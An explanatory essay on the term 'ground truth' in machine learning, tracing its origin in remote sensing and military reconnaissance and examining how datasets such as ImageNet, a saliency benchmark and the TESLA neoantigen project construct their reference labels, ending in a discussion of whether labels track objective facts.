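# Ground truth in machine learning: what the term means, who defines it, and why it can be circular

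## What does "ground truth" mean, and where does the term come from?

In machine learning, "ground truth" is the reference data that developers treat as correct when they train a model or score its output. It is the right answer for each photograph when a program sorts photographs, and it may be radiologists' diagnoses when a program reads X-rays. The term came to computing from remote sensing, the measurement of the Earth from aircraft and satellites, where it meant information collected on the ground. Scientists in that field were urging each other to drop the term as early as 1972, partly because observations on the ground can also be wrong.

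### From label to test score

For example, a team might want a model that sorts photographs of Martian craters, taken from orbit, into "fresh" (the impact happened recently) and "not fresh". The input is a photograph, which the model receives as a list of numbers for the brightness of each pixel. An annotator, a person who assigns labels, gives the photograph one of the two labels. Once the team records that label as correct, it is the reference label. The target is what the label should capture, which here is how recently the impact happened.

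Suppose the team labels 10,000 photographs. It trains the model on 9,000 of them, the training set, and keeps the other 1,000 out of training as a held-out test set. A model can do well on photographs from the training set by memorising their labels, so the team needs other photographs to find out whether it has learned anything general. Learning from labelled examples is called supervised learning.

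If the crater photograph is in the training set, its label affects what the model learns. The model outputs a probability that the crater is fresh, and a formula turns the gap between that output and the label into a number called the loss. For two-way questions, a common choice is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labelled answer. If the model gives "fresh" a probability of 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22, when the label is "fresh", and −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, when the label is "not fresh". The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss, which pushes the 0.8 up if the label is "fresh" and down if it is "not fresh".

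If the photograph is in the test set instead, it affects only the score. The team runs the finished model on all 1,000 held-out photographs and counts how often the output matches the reference label. If 920 match, the accuracy is 920/1,000, or 92%. Accuracy in this sense is the rate of agreement with the reference labels, and it is calculated the same way however well or badly those labels describe Mars.

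### The fact, the record and the stipulated answer

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, describe a catalogue of Martian craters by Daubar and colleagues (2022), who counted an impact as fresh only if they had an earlier image of the spot without the crater and a later one with it. Suppose the crater in the photograph is three years old, but no spacecraft had photographed the spot before. The fact is that the impact was recent. The recorded data are one dated image of the crater, which does not show how old the crater is. The stipulated answer under the catalogue's rule is "not fresh".

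People use "ground truth" for all of these. A model that labels this photograph "fresh" would be correct about Mars but marked wrong on the test, even though the annotator applied the rule correctly. Högberg and colleagues think some fresh impacts were probably put in the wrong class this way.

They also describe a case where the source record has no answer. A widely used mushroom dataset, with labels drawn from a field guide, has two classes, "edible" and "poisonous". Its creators put species of unknown edibility in the poisonous class and did not preserve which ones those were. This rule is sensible for someone picking mushrooms, but it is odder as a way to set reference labels, because a model that outputs "edible" for a harmless species is marked wrong if the field guide listed that species as unknown.

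Published definitions disagree on which sense is correct. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines ground truth as "Reality", the thing that actually happened, and gives the example of a model that predicts whether a first-year student will graduate within six years. ISO/IEC (2022), an AI vocabulary published jointly by two international standards bodies, defines it as the value of the target variable for a particular item of labelled input data. It notes that the term does not imply that the labelled data consistently match the real-world value. So for the three-year-old crater, the ground truth is "fresh" by Google's definition and "not fresh" by the ISO/IEC one.

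Google's definition does little harm in its own example, because a university's records of who graduated rarely depart from the fact. For craters and mushrooms the ISO/IEC sense is safer. A computer can only compare an output with a value that someone has stored, so the stored value is what training and scoring depend on, and "the fact" is a perfectly good name for the other thing. (Whether some fact stands behind every label is a separate question. For the age of a crater one plainly does.)

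### From reconnaissance to computing

The phrase is older than aerial photography. Woodhouse (2021), in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, searched the Oxford English Dictionary, databases of scientific articles and declassified CIA files for its origin. The dictionary's earliest example, from Henry Ellison's 1833 poem "The Siberian Exile's Tale", uses the phrase to mean a fundamental truth, a sense perhaps modelled on the German *Grundwahrheit*. Some nineteenth-century religious writers instead used it to mean people's everyday experience on Earth, as opposed to the truth of God in heaven.

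The technical sense appears in early 1964 in CIA files on aerial reconnaissance. A document dated 15 January uses the term without explaining it. Another, dated 10 February, describes ground truth data as complete, accurate and fully documented data on the actual target conditions, including hourly weather reports for the 24 hours before the flight, flash photographs, airport logs, and an analysis of all exposed materials in each target area. A footnote in a document of 20 February defines the term as "determining the actual state of terrestrial surface environment" in support of airborne sensors. Within six weeks, the term was being used for both a body of data and the activity of determining the conditions on the ground. The dictionary's entry for remote sensing adds a third meaning, the actual characteristics of the terrain. People seem to have confused the record with the fact for about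 as long as the technical term has existed.

The earliest civilian example in the dictionary is from a 1965 symposium paper by R. H. Alexander, who wrote that space scientists would need some direct observations at a planet's surface to establish "ground truth" and calibrate their sensors. Woodhouse found no conclusive first use and infers a military origin from the dates and subject matter of the files. Williams, whom Woodhouse does not cite, supports this inference. In *Thermography*, a short 1972 paper on the vocabulary of infrared images, he wrote that the term came from the jargon of military reconnaissance. Williams, who worked at the US Geological Survey, explained that the term had escaped scrutiny because the Department of Defense paid for much of the early research between 1960 and 1965 and kept most of it secret, so journal referees never reviewed the wording.

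By 2021, the term was far more common in other disciplines than in remote sensing. Woodhouse counted about 6,088 remote-sensing articles since 1965 with the term in the title, abstract or keywords, and 27,348 in other disciplines, of which computer science and engineering accounted for 22,302. He conjectures that the term passed from classifying military targets to classifying crops, around the time of the first Landsat satellites, and then to other disciplines. Crop mapping is similar to the crater example. Someone visits a field and notes "wheat", and that note is used to train or check software that classifies fields from above.

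### The objections

Roger Hoffer put "ground truth" in quotation marks in the title of a 1972 report on its importance, and wrote that the term had lately "fallen into disfavor". Woodhouse quotes the reasons Hoffer gave. Errors in collection had sometimes made the "truth" false. There were often so many variables that one wondered what the truth was. Some of the data also did not come from the ground, because people read them off large-scale aerial photographs or took the temperature of a lake. Hoffer preferred the term "surface observations".

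Williams was harsher, calling the term "simplistic, meaningless, and misleading" and wanting to purge it from the literature in favour of "field observation(s)". The best definition he knew came from Carl Molineux of the Air Force Cambridge Research Laboratories, who had called ground truth a philosophical hamburger around 1965. The underlying complaint is that the term implies that a person interpreting a photograph need only go and look at the feature on the ground to learn the truth. Both replacement names describe where someone made an observation without implying that it was correct. Judging by Woodhouse's counts, neither caught on.

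Woodhouse argues that when the two measurements conflict, people who call one of them the truth will blame the other. His best example concerns albedo, the share of sunlight that a surface reflects, on the Greenland ice sheet. Weather stations there measure it over at most 346 square metres of ice, while one pixel of the satellite product covers about 214,000 square metres, some 600 times as much. Ryan and colleagues (2017) used a camera on a drone to survey the ice at scales between these two and found that the stations overestimated the albedo of the wider area by up to 10%. Researchers had tended to blame such discrepancies on bias in the satellite data. The stations' instruments measured their own patch of ice well enough, but climate scientists wanted to know about the wider area.

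Woodhouse allows one exception. When the thing to record is membership of a well-defined class, such as whether a field is wheat, a person who inspects it closely can fairly claim to deliver truth on the ground. Much of machine learning uses class labels, but the exception covers only some of them, because Woodhouse excludes classes made by drawing a line across a continuous quantity, as with the boundary between forest and woodland. The label "fresh" for a crater is excluded too, since craters come in every age. Even with wheat, the person recording it may write down the wrong crop, which is Hoffer's simplest worry.

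### What measurement standards offer instead

People who test measuring methods face the same difficulty, and their vocabulary is more careful. The International Organization for Standardization's standard *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023) distinguishes the true value of a quantity from the accepted reference value, which is a value agreed upon for comparison. An accepted reference value may come from scientific theory, from experimental work by a national or international organisation, or from collaborative experiments under a scientific or engineering group. Where none of these is available, it is the mean of a specified population of measurements.

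ISO splits accuracy into trueness and precision. Trueness is how close the average of very many results from a method would be to the true value, and it is usually measured by bias, the difference between the two. Precision is how close independent results are to one another, whether or not they are right, and it is measured by the standard deviation. According to a note under the definitions of accuracy, trueness and bias, the accepted reference value replaces the true value in practice.

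A small invented example shows the consequences of that substitution. Two methods each measure the diameter of the same crater four times, and the accepted reference value is 20.0 metres.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Results (m) | 20.9, 21.1, 21.0, 21.0 | 18, 22, 19, 21 |
| Mean (m) | 21.0 | 20.0 |
| Standard deviation (m) | 0.08 | 1.8 |
| Estimated bias against the reference of 20.0 m | +1.0 | 0 |
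| Estimated bias if the true diameter is 21.0 m | 0 | −1.0 |

Against the reference, method A looks precise but biased, and method B looks scattered but true on average. If the reference is a metre too low, the judgement of their trueness reverses, but their precision doesn't change. We can't tell from the eight results whether the reference is right, and it is hard to see how anyone could find out without a better one.

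The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, says that a reference value can be a true value, which is unknown, or a conventional value, which is known. A label in a data file is known, so on this view it is a conventional value, however well it agrees with the fact.

Woodhouse proposes treating "ground truth" in remote sensing as a colloquial name for the accepted reference value, and this definition also works well for machine learning. It raises the question of who accepted the value and on what grounds, which is easy to overlook when the value is called "truth". ISO's list of origins gives some respectable answers, but a dataset that a few people labelled in a hurry and thousands of others then downloaded may not fit any of them. The definition also allows for uncertainty, which JCGM expects to accompany a reference value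 and which a bare label such as "not fresh" lacks. It leaves open whether a true value exists. Woodhouse observes that the word "truth" implies one, independent of human knowledge, while Högberg and colleagues insist that people construct every ground truth. Both can be correct about the crater, which formed on a particular date but is labelled "not fresh" because of a rule a team chose.

ISO's terms only partly carry over to machine learning. Its standard covers only methods that yield a single value on a continuous scale, and labels such as "fresh" and "not fresh" can't be averaged to compute a bias. "Accuracy" also changes meaning. ISO uses it for how close a result is to the true value, while in machine learning it is the share of items on which the output matches the label. It seems best to borrow the idea of an accepted reference value but not the formulas.

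### Ground truth and gold standard

Medical researchers often use "gold standard" where computer scientists would write "ground truth", but the terms mean different things. *What is gold standard and what is ground truth?* (Cardoso, Pereira and colleagues, 2014) explains the difference to dentists. A gold standard test is the most accurate diagnostic method available, which need not be perfect. Ground truth is the reference values that people use for comparison, which often nobody has checked or could check.

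Cardoso and colleagues give the example of a seam in the roof of the mouth that closes as people mature. Angelieri and colleagues (2013) sorted 140 CT scans of the seam into five stages, and these served as the ground truth. Three orthodontists then reclassified 30 of the images with strong agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.82 to 0.93. Cardoso and colleagues still decline to call the method a gold standard, because that would require examining the tissue under a microscope to check whether the seam is gone when a scan doesn't show it.

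Usage varies across medicine. *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists* (2025) defines the gold standard as the most accurate information available for training and evaluating a model. It describes ground truth as often a surrogate for the gold standard, because patient follow-up and molecular testing are so expensive. *The problem with the 'truth'*, a 2026 article, describes the lack of a settled gold standard for endometriosis, a disease in which tissue resembling the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. Clinicians have historically confirmed the diagnosis by surgery, with or without microscopy. Both methods have known limitations, which a team labeling MRI scans has to consider when choosing its reference.

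Ground truth may come from a gold standard or from something much weaker, and the term doesn't distinguish between them. For the craters on Mars, a pair of images from before and after the impact is about the best available evidence of age. The label "not fresh" on a spot that nobody had previously photographed rests on weaker evidence, but it is also called ground truth.

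## Who decides what goes into a ground truth?

The research team or company building a dataset usually makes nearly all the decisions behind its reference labels, most of them before any annotator sees an item. It chooses the problem, the items and the list of possible labels, then recruits annotators and writes their instructions. Afterwards it turns the annotators' answers into one label per item, discards some items and documents the process. The annotators decide only what the instructions leave open.

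Computer scientists seldom describe this work in their papers. Jaton (2017) describes it in *We get the algorithms of our ground truths*, drawing on two years in an image-processing laboratory at a European technical institute. He followed two doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher who wanted to build a new algorithm and found that they had to build a ground truth first.

### The problem

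The algorithm was for saliency detection, or finding the parts of a picture that attract a viewer's attention. Possible uses include automatic cropping and image compression. But people differ in what catches their eye. When Itti and colleagues tested the first such algorithm on ordinary photographs in 1998, they wrote that they had no objective reference to compare it with.

Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in 2007 by asking instead for the single most salient object in a picture, which an algorithm would separate from the background. They collected 130,099 images from the web and kept 20,840 that, in their view, contained only one such object. Three workers drew a rectangle around the object in each image, and the team kept the roughly 13,000 images on which the three rectangles shared at least 80% of their pixels. Nine other workers then drew rectangles on 5,000 of these, and the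 average of the nine rectangles became the reference for each image.

Other researchers adopted this ground truth and its definition of saliency, though they objected to the rectangles. Wang and Li pointed out in 2008 that a rectangle can favour the worse of two algorithms. Suppose a bird fills 60 of the 100 pixels inside its rectangle. An algorithm that traces the bird exactly finds only 60 of the 100 reference pixels, so its recall (the share of the reference that it finds) is 60%. A cruder algorithm that marks the whole rectangle has 100% recall. If the reference is the bird's outline instead, both algorithms have 100% recall, but the cruder one's precision (the share of the pixels it marks that belong to the reference) falls to 60%. Wang and Li traced the outlines of 300 objects by hand.

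When the three researchers began their project in November 2013, they thought the problem as earlier research had defined it was unrealistic. Ordinary photographs are cluttered, but the pictures in existing ground truths mostly had one or two objects and few faces. The group wanted an algorithm that would find several objects and faces, trace their outlines and estimate how important each one was. They chose this problem partly because one of them had already worked on separating objects from their backgrounds and another on detecting faces. Crowdsourcing, in which many people do small paid tasks online, had also made it affordable to collect many opinions on each picture.

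### The items

The group spent the next two months choosing 800 photographs, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They chose 632 that contained faces, because faces were to be the project's main contribution. One member recognised players in a basketball photograph and suggested avoiding pictures like it, since annotators might mark a face only because they knew it. These choices were reasonable, but in making them the researchers settled much of what "salient" would mean before they asked any annotators.

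Choosing items for a dataset includes choosing the format in which to store them. The makers of MNIST, a 1990s dataset of handwritten digits, shrank its images from 128 by 128 pixels to 28 by 28, less than 5% of the original pixels, because of the limits of computers at the time. Högberg and colleagues point out that researchers have since trained thousands of classifiers that accept only the small format, so anyone with a sharper modern scan has to shrink it before using one of them.

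In medicine, developers often have to choose among existing hospital records. For *This ground truth is muddy anyway* (2025), Högberg interviewed 15 researchers and doctoral students developing medical AI in Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands. One, who worked on predicting breast cancer, cited studies in which one hospital's judgements were, in extreme cases, four times as accurate as another's. His team therefore tried to select data from elite hospitals, such as university hospitals, which probably gives better labels but a narrower sample. Another interviewee had images from only one hospital, which used one make of scanner, and worried that her model would learn to recognise tumours only in images from that machine.

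### The list of possible labels

Annotators rarely choose the categories, and the choice can greatly change a model's score. Högberg and colleagues describe how Barrett and colleagues (2022) trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, which it did with 74% accuracy. The team then assigned the same pixels to five broader types and trained a new model, which reached 92%.

A shorter list of terrain types makes the task easier. Suppose the first model mislabeled 26 of every 100 pixels, 18 of them by confusing two types that the shorter list combines. Merging the labels would then raise the accuracy from 74% to 92% without any change to the model. (The team trained its second model afresh, so the real gain may have come about differently.) Whether the shorter list is better depends on who is using it. The higher accuracy might not help people choosing a rover's landing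 site much, because they might need a distinction that the shorter list drops.

The mushroom dataset's list of classes was also shortened to two, with species of unknown edibility counted as "poisonous". The dataset doesn't record which species these were, so nobody can use it to rerun the many published experiments with three classes and see whether the conclusions change.

The people who assign labels can also use only a small part of the list available to them. One of Högberg's interviewees, who used diagnosis codes from health records to look for risk factors, said there were thousands of diagnoses but doctors used maybe a hundred of them. A model trained on those codes learns doctors' coding habits as well as patterns in the diseases.

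### The annotators and their instructions

The saliency group wanted crowd workers to trace outlines, but one member expected the work to be sloppy, or else too slow and expensive, so they asked for rectangles instead. Thirty paid workers drew tens of thousands of rectangles around whatever they found salient in early 2014, at a total cost of about US$950. The researchers traced the outlines themselves, reasoning that people disagree about what is salient but hardly ever about where a tree ends. The workers therefore helped decide which objects counted as salient, but not where their outlines went.

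Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) built ImageNet, one of the most widely used datasets in computer vision. They took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy. For each category, they entered the synonyms into several image search engines. For the dog breed "whippet", they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They translated their queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian to find more images. The searches returned over 10,000 candidate images per category on average, but only about 10% of image search results were accurate, so people had to check them.

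The checkers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a definition of one category, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate images, and had to pick out the images that contained the object, even if the scene was cluttered. By 2009 the dataset had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries helped label the images, according to Högberg and colleagues.

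As Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) explain in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, these workers could only accept or reject the label of the search that had found each image, and they did not know what the other categories were. The version of ImageNet that most researchers use for testing has 1,000 classes, including 24 breeds of terrier. If a search for one breed returned a picture of another, a worker who was not an expert on terriers would probably accept it, and had no way to suggest the right breed.

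The workers also could not choose which object counted as the main one in a picture. Tsipras and colleagues had new annotators look at 10,000 of the images, and found that 2,156 contained objects from more than one ImageNet class. In 650 of those, most annotators thought the main object was not the labelled one. In some pictures labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, a military uniform was more prominent than the helmet.

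Yes-or-no questions were still a sensible way to label millions of images, because nobody can expect an untrained person to choose among 1,000 classes. Tsipras and colleagues had to give their own annotators a shortlist, and they used ten trained models to help draw it up.

The workers also had no say in whether a category made sense. Several researchers later found the original categories for people highly problematic. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) reports that these categories were filtered in the latest version for "safety" and "imageability", meaning roughly whether a term is inoffensive and whether a picture can show what it refers to.

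Many companies buy their labels from outsourcing firms, where the client decides what counts as correct. For *Whose Truth?*, Miceli (2022) did fieldwork at two such firms, in Argentina and Bulgaria, and interviewed workers, managers and machine learning practitioners. The workers had precarious jobs under continuous surveillance. Narrow instructions, restrictive software and local economic crises kept them obedient to managers and clients, and a client with enough money could impose its preferred "truth values" on the data. Two firms can't show how common this is, but the problem probably extends beyond them, because workers whose income depends on following the client's instructions have little reason to report that the categories don't fit the pictures.

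The choice of annotators matters especially when the label records a preference. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) used the judgements of 40 contractors to make the language model GPT-3 behave more as its users wanted. They warned that the contractors were "clearly not representative" of everyone who would use the model or be affected by it.

### Doctors as annotators

Doctors have far more authority than crowd workers, and the developers who use doctors' labels often lack the training to check them. One of Högberg's interviewees recruited neurologists to mark the regions of the brain on images, slice by slice, which could take a neurologist a whole day for a single brain. The interviewee thought this was worth the expense because he was an expert in training algorithms, not in anatomy.

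Most of the other interviewees relied on judgements that doctors had made in the course of their work. A researcher training models to find anomalies in ultrasound images said that a doctor might have seen an anomaly and failed to record it. He had to assume that the records were right in order to have a ground truth at all. The risk of omission varies with the condition. Type 2 diabetes that nobody is treating with medication is much easier to leave out of a medical record than a heart attack.

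Another interviewee complained that if the ground truth is what the doctor said about an image, a model trained on it learns the doctor's mistakes and can't score better than the doctor on the test. The breast cancer team partly addressed this by giving more weight to whether a woman had cancer five years after a scan than to what the radiologist had said at the time, so that they could find out whether a model had picked up early signs the radiologist missed. This approach requires a five-year wait and only works for conditions that become apparent later.

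Högberg summarises a study by Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) of how a hospital evaluated five machine learning tools. When the tools did not work as the managers had hoped, the managers examined the accuracy scores, then the labels behind them, and then how the hospital's own experts reached good judgements when they were unsure. The labels contained the experts' conclusions, which Lebovitz and colleagues call "know-what", but not the know-how that mattered in practice. A tool could therefore score well against the labels and still disappoint the experts who had produced labels of the same kind.

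### From several answers to one label

When several annotators look at the same item, the people running the project choose how to combine their annotations. The saliency group overlaid all the workers' rectangles for each picture to map how many people had marked each spot. They used a standard formula to remove the areas that few people had marked. Then they spent a week tracing the objects in what remained, and set each object's degree of saliency to the map's average value in that area.

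Deng and colleagues noticed that some categories needed more votes than others. For each category, they had at least ten people vote on a sample of images, and used the results to estimate how likely an image was to belong to the category, given its votes. Their estimates for two categories were as follows.

| Votes on an image | Confidence that it shows a cat | Confidence that it shows a Burmese cat |
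|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 0 no | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes, 0 no | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 yes, 0 no | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |

The team's choice of confidence threshold determines which images get in. If the team had required a confidence of 0.95, two yes votes would have been enough for "cat", but three would not have been enough for "Burmese cat".

*The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) describes a simpler rule for a large image dataset from Google. When the answers came from internet users, whom Google couldn't train, the team took the majority of seven. When they came from Google's own trained annotators, it took the majority of three for difficult classes, such as ginger beer, and a single answer for easy ones. Two labels in the dataset may look equally certain even though one rests on seven people's answers and the other on one person's. With only one answer, nobody can tell whether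 a second annotator would have disagreed.

### What gets thrown away

Liu and colleagues kept about one in ten of the images they collected, and they dropped the ones on which people disagreed. ImageNet's makers also left out images that failed to get a convincing majority. Leaving out these images makes the labels cleaner, but it also means that models are tested on fewer of the confusing images that they will have to handle in use.

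Sometimes projects discard items because of cost. For *Groundwork for AI*, Jaton (2023) interviewed 12 bioinformaticians who had worked on TESLA, a project to build a ground truth for cancer immunotherapy. The items were neoantigens, fragments of mutated proteins that appear on the surface of tumour cells. Some provoke an immune response, and researchers hope to direct a patient's own immune cells against those. Many teams had written algorithms to predict which neoantigens would provoke a response, but each team judged its algorithm by its own measures. In 2016 the Parker Institute for Cancer Immunotherapy, a non-profit, set out to give them a common reference.

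The organisers recruited 28 teams, of which 25 finished, and gave them genetic data from nine patients. Some teams returned 50 candidates and others up to 100,000. The organisers couldn't afford to test them all, so they chose 608, keeping as far as possible each team's top five and the candidates that appeared most often in the teams' top 50. In laboratory tests, 37 of the 608 passed. The tests took about six months and cost between $5 million and $10 million, by the interviewees' estimates, or roughly $8,000 to $16,000 per candidate.

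Some participants complained that the organisers had dropped promising candidates because too few other teams had listed them. They had a point, because a good benchmark should reward an algorithm that finds what the others miss. Here, unless a team ranked a candidate in its top five, the candidate's chance of being tested depended on whether other algorithms had also picked it.

The tests drew criticism soon after the data appeared in November 2020. Westcott and colleagues (2021) argued that the tests relied on patients' immune cells, which work poorly in advanced cancer, so the labels might be wrong for some neoantigens that failed but could provoke a response under treatment. One contributor to TESLA also told Jaton that a neoantigen that passes is not necessarily an effective target in the clinic, so even a correct label may not record what doctors want to know.

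Researchers kept using TESLA anyway because they had no other reference of its size, no standard test addressed the new objections, and starting again would have meant paying for the whole process a second time. Jaton worries that people who depend on the dataset will play down findings that count against it. That risk is real, but the alternative at the time was for every team to go back to evaluating its own work. A flawed common reference is arguably better than none for comparing algorithms, as long as nobody mistakes a high score for evidence that a treatment will work.

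### Testing the algorithm on the result

The three researchers in the saliency group tested their algorithm against their own ground truth, which they had ready by March 2014. They used 250 randomly chosen pictures to design the algorithm and the rest to test it. It clearly beat the published algorithms they compared it with, and they submitted a paper to an important European conference.

The reviewers rejected the paper in June. They found the technical work sound but objected that the group had tested the algorithm only on a ground truth it had made itself, and they asked for results on existing ones. A member of the group told Jaton that this made no sense, because most of the other datasets had no more than ten pictures with faces. Jaton's own explanation is that the older algorithms would have done better on the older ground truths, because those algorithms were built to find one object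 in the middle of a picture.

He concludes that "we get the algorithms of our ground truths", and that two algorithms built for different ground truths can't be ranked against each other, only described as different. This seems right for an overall ranking, but the reviewers' request was also reasonable, because a poor result on the older pictures would have shown readers what was lost by designing the new algorithm to handle faces and clutter. A year later the group submitted the same algorithm and ground truth to a smaller conference and won an award for the paper, which this time presented the ground truth as the main contribution and the algorithm as an example of its use.

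### What is documented

The dataset's creators also decide what to document, and the people who rely most on that documentation have often never met them. Högberg and colleagues complain that the documentation for the 1,000-class version of ImageNet has too little information about its sources, sampling, classes and annotators for others to judge whether the dataset suits their purpose. They also cite a case in which the creators of openly available MRI datasets had processed the data without documenting the processing. The processing made the task artificially easy, and a model's performance fell by 47% on newly collected scans.

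As one remedy, Gebru and colleagues (2021) proposed that dataset creators answer a set of questions, called a "datasheet", about a dataset's purpose, collection and limitations. Miceli wants the workers to help write the documentation, so that it preserves their disagreements and lets them influence the instructions. In *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Jaton suggests that social scientists and computer scientists describe the process together. These proposals would help readers see which choices people made, but a description alone can't show how much a choice affected the results.

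Högberg and colleagues recommend building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing the results on each. They accept that this takes more resources, but argue that overestimating a model's performance can lead to greater losses. The approach is more practical when new labels are easy to produce. The Mars team only had to sort the same pixels into broader classes, whereas a second version of TESLA would need months of new laboratory work.

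## Is there a fact for the labels to get right?

For many targets, there is clearly a fact for the labels to get right. A team chooses which question its labels answer, but its choices don't determine whether a patient died within a year. Whether a comment is offensive depends at least partly on how people respond to it, so people's judgements count as evidence in a different way than they do for a death. Often there is a fact but the labels record something else, such as what a patient's care cost when the developers wanted to know how ill the patient was.

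### Four kinds of target

| Kind of target | Example | Usual reference label | How the label can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome that happens whatever anyone says | A patient dies within a year | An entry in a death register | The register misses a death abroad |
| A hidden state known through imperfect signs | A patient has skin cancer | A pathologist's reading of a biopsy | The pathologist misreads the sample |
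| Something that depends on people's responses | A comment is offensive | A majority vote of annotators | The annotators differ from the comment's readers |
| Something fixed by stipulation | A proof obeys the rules of a formal system | The output of a proof-checking program | The program has a bug |

Whether a patient dies doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, though it may depend on people's actions. Whether a patient has cancer doesn't depend on opinion either, but doctors have to infer it from signs. Tal (2023) points out in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* that reliable signs are not enough to make a good dataset. Doctors in the US typically diagnose Black patients with skin cancer at a later stage, so a collection of biopsies may contain few early cancers from Black patients. A screening model could match every label in that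 collection and still be poor at detecting early cancer in those patients.

Stipulated targets offer the most certainty. Högberg and colleagues cite a team that inserted artificial cancer nodules into real lung scans to compare how well neural networks and people found them. The team knew where each nodule was because it had put them there, but that doesn't show whether the artificial nodules look like real tumours in patients. *Position: There Is No Ground Truth* (2025) makes a similar criticism of research on predicting the behaviour of wireless channels, where the "ground truth" is often the output of an idealised simulation.

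People also choose the rules of a formal system, but they can't then vote on what follows from those rules. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, quotes the columnist Marilyn vos Savant as saying that "math answers aren't determined by votes". He adds that some targets are objective in theory but badly defined in practice. When the language model Claude Opus 4.5 took a test called CORE-Bench, its answers exposed errors in the automatic grading, and correcting those errors raised its score.

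### The argument that every ground truth is a construction

Högberg and colleagues argue that every ground truth is a human construction and not an objective truth. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. To make a ground truth, people have to make many decisions, from which sources to trust to who checks the labels.
2. They could have decided otherwise, and other decisions would have produced a different ground truth for the same task.
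3. No annotator is a neutral instrument. Experts disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier answers, and crowds vary too.
4. So a ground truth is contingent and partly subjective, and nobody should treat it as a mirror of the natural world.

They apply this even to direct measurement, where someone has to choose the instrument, its location and how often to read it, and may base those choices on the budget. The saliency group's 800 photographs and TESLA's 608 candidates are good evidence that such decisions matter.

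The conclusion seems right as a claim about datasets, but readers can easily take it as the larger claim that there is no objective fact for the dataset to record. Högberg and colleagues come close to this larger claim when they recommend talking of "constructing sense" of data instead of "making sense" of it, because they think "making sense" assumes that a ground truth exists independently and is there to be identified.

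The larger claim doesn't follow from the premises. For example, whoever keeps a death register has to decide whether to include people who died abroad, and which date to enter when someone finds a body days after the death. Each decision changes the register without changing who has died.

The two sets of labels for the surface of Mars, one with 14 types of terrain and the other with five, are answers to different questions. A patch of ground can belong to both a narrow type and a broader type that includes it, so both labels can be correct. A realist can therefore accept both sets.

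Mushroom labels, by contrast, can contradict each other. Suppose the original dataset labels a species of unknown edibility "poisonous", and a second team tests it, finds it harmless and labels it "edible". Both labels are about whether the species is edible, so at most one is right. Rival ground truths may be about different questions or may contradict each other, but neither case is a reason to think there is no fact for the labels to get right.

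Högberg and colleagues seem to accept this in their own examples. They write of "genuinely fresh impacts" that the crater catalogue probably labelled "not fresh", and they ask whether the choice about the mushrooms introduced errors, which is possible only if there is a fact for the labels to get wrong. The more charitable reading of their view is therefore the modest claim they call "situated reliability", that a ground truth is reliable only in a given context, which its makers should specify.

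They also reply to several objections, including that the datasets in use are simply the best representations of natural facts. They answer that other choices would have given a different dataset, and that people who ignore this will miss possibly better choices. For the craters, an obvious standard for a better choice is that it puts fewer recent impacts in the wrong class, which presupposes a fact about when each impact happened. A constructionist could say instead that a better choice is one that is more useful to the project. This works well for the terrain types but less well for mushrooms, because how useful the mushroom labels are depends on which mushrooms make people ill.

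Another objection assumes that the expert is either an oracle, who is always right, or a sensor, who records neutrally. Högberg and colleagues reply that medical experts' assessments vary, both between experts and for the same expert on different occasions. This variation shows that experts are not always right, but there is still a fact about the tumour, just as a room still has a temperature when two thermometers disagree. If one radiologist calls a lump malignant and another calls it benign, one of them is wrong.

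They argue that more data, or more kinds of data, would not solve the problem because nothing can eliminate contingency. They are right that contingency will remain, since someone always has to choose the data. But contingency doesn't necessarily lead to error. A dataset could depend on human choices at every step and still have every label right.

### Wheat and treetops

Woodhouse accepts the term "ground truth" for crop mapping, where labels depend on both human choices and a fact. People invented the category "wheat" and decided to map fields instead of individual plants. Given those choices, what is growing in a field determines its correct label.

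Even here, the label has to describe what the model receives. Woodhouse's checklist for using the term includes how close in time and space the two observations are. If someone writes down "wheat" in June and the satellite photographs the field in October, after the farmer has ploughed it, "wheat" is the wrong label for the picture, even though it was correct in June.

The height of a forest canopy is a harder case because, although it is a physical quantity, it has no single definition. Woodhouse lists seven, and different definitions can give answers several metres apart for the same group of trees. In an invented group of four trees that are 10, 10, 20 and 30 metres tall, the average height is 17.5 metres. Some foresters weight each tree by the cross-section of its trunk, and if the cross-sections are in the ratio 1:1:3:5, the weighted average is (10 + 10 + 60 + 150)/10, or 23 metres.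 Others count only the tallest trees, which here could give 30 metres.

Each tree has a height, but "the height of the canopy" has no single value until someone picks a formula. Woodhouse wonders whether it is one true value or many different ideas. The constructionist has a stronger case here than with wheat, because the choice of formula determines which quantity the label records as well as how accurately. Still, once the forester has chosen the plain average, 17.5 metres is right and 23 is wrong, whatever anyone prefers.

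### When people's responses make the fact

Philosophers call some attributes response-dependent. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) explains that a response-dependent account identifies an attribute, such as redness, with the disposition to produce specified responses in specified beings under specified conditions. Being square is the usual contrast. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains that an object has its shape independently of how people see or touch it. On a response-dependent account of offensiveness, a comment is offensive if it tends to offend certain readers in certain circumstances.

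For example, the judges of a literary prize can be wrong about which novel sold the most copies, but not about which novel won the prize, because their verdict decides the winner. This is true even if they have poor taste.

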